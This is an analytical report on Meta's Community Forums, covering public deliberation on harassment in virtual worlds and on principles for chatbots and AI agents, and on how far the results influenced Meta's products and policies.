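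Goyal and colleagues read this as a sign that people were reconsidering their views. The effect is consistent but small. It works out to about 62% of pairs of proposals keeping their order after deliberation, compared with 65% without it. So people who had read and discussed nothing reordered the proposals almost as much. Few people have settled opinions about harassment in virtual worlds, and many answers on both questionnaires were probably close to guesses. That is a reason to let people study the subject first, as Harris wanted, and also a reason not to treat a difference of a few points between two proposals as an instruction.

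Participants liked the event, and their scores on nine factual questions rose by about ten percentage points. More than 80% said the experts and the briefing were balanced, 78% said members of their group took part about equally, and 82% would recommend the method to Meta for future decisions. These ratings are probably somewhat inflated, because they come from people who were paid to attend and stayed to the end, but they are still evidence that participants did not feel steered. Most participants (79%) were also confident that Meta would take the results seriously.

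### Meta's response

Meta announced the results in late June 2023 but appears never to have given the public response that Harris had promised. On its page about the forum, updated in March 2026, Meta states the forum's subject and size and calls it an important pilot that established "proof of concept", but does not mention the 56 proposals.

The only effect Meta reports in its overview of all its forums, updated in June 2026, is that the metaverse forum "played a direct role" in its decision to offer "mute assist" to creators of public worlds in Horizon, its virtual-reality platform. Mute assist is a form of automatic speech detection, which was on the forum's agenda, so the link is plausible. But the forum's main question was what to do in members-only worlds, not public ones. Meta also offers mute assist to creators as a tool, whereas most of the proposals in Stanford's summary were about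 what platforms should do themselves or require of creators.

Meta's rules for members-only worlds resemble some of the proposals. According to Meta's *What happens when you report someone in a members-only world in Worlds*, a world is hidden from non-members if its creator leaves a report unresolved for 14 days. If the creator still does nothing, Meta can block new members and eventually remove the world permanently. Of these three measures, only hiding the space had majority support at the forum. The comparison is loose because Meta's rules deal with ignored reports, while the forum considered repeated bullying. Meta's overview doesn't connect these rules with the forum, so if the forum did influence them, the company missed an easy chance to show it.

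### Should the advice bind Meta?

Ovadya advised on and observed the metaverse forum without pay. In his July 2023 Wired article, *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It's Turning to AI*, Ovadya (2023) concluded that the forum proved a company can run such a process worldwide, but said that participants needed more power and the process needed to be more open. He had promoted the idea since 2021 and had an interest in its success, so his criticism deserves more weight than his praise.

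His original proposal would have given users more power. Zuckerberg would have paid an independent organisation to run the assembly and committed to following its recommendations. Interested parties would have argued their case before the users, and anyone could have watched the hearings live. Meta adopted the outside organisers and the representative sample but did not commit to following the users' recommendations.

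*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), a framework that Ovadya later developed with colleagues, places a process that only informs decisions at level 1, one step above a company deciding by itself. Meta's later forums on AI are at that level, and the metaverse forum would be too. The Oversight Board's rulings on posts reach level 4, which covers regular binding decisions, although the Board was not designed to represent the public. Harris helped to build both the Board and the forums. The forums have a claim to speak for users but no authority over posts.

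In his three texts, Harris gives reasons for seeking a forum's advice but does not explain why that advice should not bind Meta. He says that more voices could improve the quality of Meta's rules, that participants proved able to handle hard questions, and that the forums were an experiment the company was still evaluating. On this view, advice is worth having even if Meta rejects some of it. A Meta representative later made a similar case to Democracy Technologies, calling the commitment "very real" while saying that the company was still working out how best to use such input.

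The forums' design provides a better argument for keeping their advice non-binding. Participants rated 56 proposals one at a time, and a list of the proposals that won majorities is not a workable policy, because some may be expensive, overlap with others, or fail in practice. In the pilots, participants voted without knowing how effective the options were. Meta, unlike the participants, would also have to answer to courts and regulators for whatever it built.

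These objections count against binding Meta to every majority in a long survey. They are weaker against a promise to follow the result on one narrow question, if the company has already checked that it can carry out each option. The climate pilots were close to this. Meta offered four options, including doing nothing, and could have agreed in advance to adopt the winner. That would have carried little risk, and people outside the company would have known that the vote counted.

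Meta could also keep its freedom to refuse and still have a duty to answer participants, as it already accepts with the Oversight Board. Harris came close to this when he promised forum participants a response and an explanation, but he set no deadline, and no outside body was there to hold Meta to the promise.

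## The Community Forums on AI and their influence on Meta

Readers can only infer Harris's view of AI from what he wrote about social media. His argument applies easily to AI, since a few companies also decide how chatbots talk to a great many people.

Clegg applied that reasoning to AI in June 2023, in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*. He explained that developers give a model "values", which guide it and help it evaluate its own answers. He thought these values should reflect views from across society, and he cited the same Irish and Canadian precedents as Harris in almost the same words. He promised only that the principles participants chose "could then help inform our systems".

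Kris Rose, formerly Meta's head of governance insights and now at IBM, argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that the public should set the values and priorities for AI and experts should work out how to meet them. He suggests a "People's Constitutional AI Council" that could move from advising to oversight, which neither Harris nor Clegg proposed. Rose also argues that consultation rebuilds trust, citing Taiwan, where citizens' trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 after the government introduced new digital tools and changed how it communicated. Taiwan also changed its government in those years, so the increase is weak evidence that consultation rebuilds trust, especially when a company does the consulting.

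### The 2023 forum on chatbots

In the October 2023 forum, 1,545 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed two questions: what principles should guide chatbots when they give advice, and when they interact with people or help people interact with one another. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) treats the event as four separate deliberations because the polling firm YouGov recruited each country's sample independently. Another 1,108 people served as controls.

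YouGov interviewed about 16,000 people, and only a third expressed interest in taking part. About 39% of those it then invited completed the process. Chang and colleagues adjusted the results for age, gender and education, and concluded that they apply to each country's whole population. That conclusion is too strong for a sample of volunteers, and the control group doesn't help, because YouGov drew it from the same interested third.

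The table gives the share of participants who favoured nine of the proposals after deliberating.

| Proposal for AI chatbots | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations if users know and can see and delete them | 83% | 81% | 88% | 78% |
| Use past conversations if users know | 78% | 74% | 84% | 75% |
| Limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance | 78% | 78% | 77% | 73% |
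| Be predictable and inoffensive by default | 73% | 66% | 66% | 67% |
| Be as humanlike as possible if users know | 63% | 58% | 62% | 52% |
| Use data such as online activity to personalise | 65% | 32% | 59% | 43% |
| Let informed users do as they like, including romance | 38% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Use past conversations even if users don't know | 30% | 25% | 38% | 34% |
| Be as humanlike as possible even if users don't know | 24% | 15% | 19% | 19% |

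The memory proposal with a right to delete was the most popular in every country but Germany, where 84% wanted chatbots to cite only peer-reviewed science or discussions in the major press. Few people supported humanlike chatbots that might deceive users, or using a chatbot's help in a relationship without telling the other person.

Support was much higher when users were informed, but participants didn't ask for much disclosure. When they chose how often a chatbot should disclose that it is a bot, the most popular answer in all four countries was only once, at registration. Support for a reminder with every reply fell from 34% to 19% in the United States and from 22% to 6% in Spain. A company could satisfy many of these participants with a notice at sign-up, although nearly as many Spaniards and Americans wanted periodic reminders.

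The countries differed most over personal data. Brazilians were twice as likely as Germans to support chatbots using people's online activity to personalise answers when the proposal did not mention permission. When it did, a majority in every country agreed. Spain was the only country where a majority wanted chatbots to be humanlike when the question set no conditions, and support there had risen from 38% to 54%. Support for letting chatbots respond to emotional cues if users knew was highest among Germans (76%) and lowest among Americans (61%).

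In Brazil, support for letting people use chatbots as they wish was much lower when the question mentioned romance. There, 64% agreed that users, whether informed or not, should be able to interact with chatbots in any way they desire "within legal bounds", but only 38% agreed that informed users should be able to use them in any way they like, "including romantic relationships". The Behavioural Insights Team, which analysed a sample of the discussions, found strong feeling against such relationships in Spain and Brazil, but in the survey opposition was highest in Germany. A majority of Americans favoured limiting chatbots to friendship, but the generations disagreed. Before the discussions, people under 45 were 20 to 40 points more permissive than older people on proposals about relationships and free use.

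### How far opinions moved

The proposal to use past conversations without informing the user shows how the forum measured change. Before the event, 44% of American participants favoured it and 36% opposed it. Afterwards 34% favoured it and 52% opposed it, while the share who didn't know fell from 10% to 4%. On the 0-to-10 scale, the average rating fell from 5.11 to 4.15. But the American controls had also cooled on the idea, from 5.14 to 4.77. Subtracting their change leaves the effect of deliberation:

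(4.15 − 5.11) − (4.77 − 5.14) = −0.96 + 0.37 = −0.59

So deliberation accounts for about three-fifths of the fall. In Brazil the control group hardly changed, and the effect was −1.15, the largest for any proposal in any country. In Germany the control group fell half as far as the participants, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

Most proposals showed no clear effect. Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in each of four countries and found 30 significant differences among the 144 comparisons: 11 in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about seven significant differences. The German results are the least reliable, because participants and controls there differed on 13 proposals before the event. German participants began 1.1 points below the controls on allowing romantic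 use, then rose by half a point. Some of that rise may be regression toward the mean after an unusually low first score.

Meta's own summary exaggerated how much participants' views changed. Broxmeyer wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that their perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5%". In Stanford's tables, 20.5 points is the increase in the share of Germans who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or produce false information. The largest shifts in a country's support or opposition were about 16 points. Broxmeyer also wrote that deliberation raised support for using past conversations when users know about it. Support rose in Spain and the United States but fell slightly in Brazil and Germany, and Spain was the only country where participants' views shifted significantly more than the control group's.

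Participants learned enough to give better-informed opinions than an ordinary poll collects, but many still lacked basic knowledge at the end. After the briefing, the discussions and the expert panels, 60% of German participants could say what a hallucination is, but only half of the Americans and a third of the Brazilians could.

The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact also rose by four to nine points in each country, and the share who had tried ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by seven to 12. Because Meta sells AI and sponsored the forum, these results make it reasonable to suspect that the briefing promoted the product. But agreement that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in both Spain and the United States, so participants had evidently heard about the drawbacks too.

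### The forums on AI agents

By October 2024, Meta was asking about AI agents, which take actions for a user as well as answer questions. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports a control group of 1,033 people.

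Participants considered 19 proposals. On personalisation, they preferred that users actively choose what an agent remembers, rather than having memory on by default or being asked only once, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the centre that houses the lab. Meta reports the same finding as support for memory "as long as transparency and user controls are in place". That is a looser standard, which a company could meet with a switch deep in the settings menu.

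Participants also welcomed some initiative from agents. They wanted an agent to ask clarifying questions before producing anything, and fewer of them thought proactive agents were intrusive after deliberating than before. They were less comfortable with an agent completing tasks on its own if they could not see what it was doing. They preferred agents tailored to their culture or region over standardised ones.

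Stanford's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* adds that participants favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues, and wanted users to know when an agent was doing so. They were more willing to let agents help with real-life relationships if the other person knew. Neither Stanford's summaries nor Meta's gives a result on romance with the agent itself, so the clear 2023 preference for friendly companionship comes only from four countries in Europe and the Americas. The summaries also give almost no percentages, so readers cannot tell a narrow majority from a near-consensus.

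In 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab expanded the exercise to include several companies. Its *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* named Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal as the original members, with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, as adviser. DoorDash and Microsoft joined later. That November, 503 people in the United States and India discussed what AI agents should do for them.

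Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones, as Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports. They were more open to the risky uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent finalised an action. They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it. They were less keen on the alternative described in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, in which the agent infers a user's culture from location or language.

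The approval requirement is the most usable advice from any of the AI forums because users can see whether an agent asks before it spends money. But Meta names no change that followed in its account, and each of the six companies sharing the forum can wait for the others to act first. Stanford planned another industry forum with more companies for 2026.

### What Meta says it changed

Meta claims a large effect for the 2023 forum. The results "helped shape some of the most foundational choices" in the design of its generative AI products, according to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, which it updated in March 2026. It names these effects:

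- Participants' wish for control and transparency guided features that disclose AI activity, such as user notifications.
- Their support for memory, if users know about it, informed the company's strategy on what chatbots remember.
- The results helped a team of design and product experts to give AI agents a more neutral default experience.
- Participants' concern for vulnerable users informed product strategy.

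The neutral default is the most convincing evidence of influence, because Meta says what kind of team made the decision and what it chose. The default also matches the view of at least two-thirds of participants in each country, who wanted chatbots to be predictable and inoffensive by default. Memory is weaker evidence, because a company that sells a personal assistant has its own reasons to want it to remember people, and Meta would probably have built the feature anyway. The forum may have affected the conditions under which the assistant remembers people. Yet Meta cites the "overwhelming consensus" for memory with the user's knowledge and does not mention the even more popular version, in which users could also see and delete their history.

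A better test is a result that would have restricted Meta's products. In results Stanford published in April 2024, at least 73% of participants in every country wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship. Meta's chatbot guidelines, which reporters revealed in August 2025, had still allowed "sensual" roleplay with children. The forum's participants were adults and were asked about users in general, so they never voted on a rule for children. But a chatbot limited to friendship could not have had those conversations with anyone. Meta does not list companionship among the matters the forum influenced, and has given no public reason for departing from the participants' view. The forum appears to have had little or no effect on this question, which mattered more than the choice of a default tone.

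The guidelines also make it hard to give Meta much credit for the item about vulnerable users, since children are the most obvious vulnerable group. Concern for vulnerable users may well have shaped some products, but Meta doesn't name any.

In March 2026, almost a year and a half after the 2024 forum, Meta described the results as "a helpful perspective" on the way to "personal superintelligence", its term for powerful AI tailored to each person. Meta reported no product change or other effect of the forum. It had not yet released its agent Muse, so this account cannot show whether the results influenced Muse.

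### Who chose the questions and who can check the effect

Meta sponsored the 2023 forum and chose its four countries. Meta's generative AI and governance teams set the topics together with the Stanford team, according to Democracy Technologies, an outlet that observed the event. Outsiders helped shape how the questions were presented. The Behavioural Insights Team wrote educational materials, and an outside advisory committee vetted the briefing.

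Canning Malkin, a researcher on citizens' assemblies, considers this power over the agenda a central problem. Malkin told Democracy Technologies that public bodies seldom approach such events neutrally, and that the limits they impose put "a ceiling" on the discussion before anyone has picked the participants. Private companies complicate the problem further. In *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, Malkin and Alnemr (2024) examine the purpose, process and results of projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and compare them with the broader aims of deliberative democracy.

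The 2023 agenda supports Malkin's concern. Its twelve topics covered how a chatbot should behave toward its user, and some, such as romance and the use of personal data, were awkward for Meta. None dealt with children, Meta's training data, or whether Meta should release a particular product. Meta has since come closer to the question of power. According to Meta's list of its forums, in November 2025 it asked 550 people in India and the United States who should decide the rules for wearable technology.

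Meta also prefers broad topics. In its overview of the forums, Meta says it looks for questions that "affect an entire governance category, not just a single product", which lets it return to the answers for years. The drawback is that many different products can fit a broad principle. If participants ask for transparency, almost any notice will count as a response, whereas a vote on one feature would give Meta a specific proposal to accept or refuse.

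Outsiders can check participants' opinions much more easily than the forums' influence on Meta. Stanford published the 2023 ratings for every proposal, and these reveal the errors in Broxmeyer's summary. *DeliberationBench* (2026), by other researchers, uses the American results and those of three other Deliberative Polls as a benchmark for how language models influence users' views. Meta is also supporting a group of independent researchers who will study the forums' data. None of this gives outsiders access to Meta's product decisions, and only Meta reports what the forums changed. In 2023 it had made no agreement with participants about what would follow, and some of them were unsure why Meta was consulting them.

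In April 2025 Meta promised to publish more about how it uses the results, and the Stanford lab promised to hold calls to tell participants from every forum since 2022 how Meta had responded. Meta has since partly kept its promise. It has published more detail on the 2023 forum than before, but nothing comparable on the 2024 one.

Weeks after the reports about Meta's guidelines, Alice Siu, the Stanford lab's associate director, argued for continued public input in *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025). She cited the reports as a reminder that small groups write the rules for AI in private. Siu argues that competition, haste and blind spots lead even well-meaning companies astray, and that a varied group of users will raise questions their staff miss. Siu helps to run the forums and so has a stake in their reputation, but the 2023 results support her argument, since ordinary people had told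 Meta to keep its chatbots out of romance well before the scandal.

The same episode shows the limits of the remedy, since Meta had the advice and its chatbot rules still allowed what participants had opposed. Siu accepts that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and wants companies to build public input into product development and policymakers to give them incentives to do so. That would produce more consultation but would not by itself require a company to explain why it had rejected the advice.
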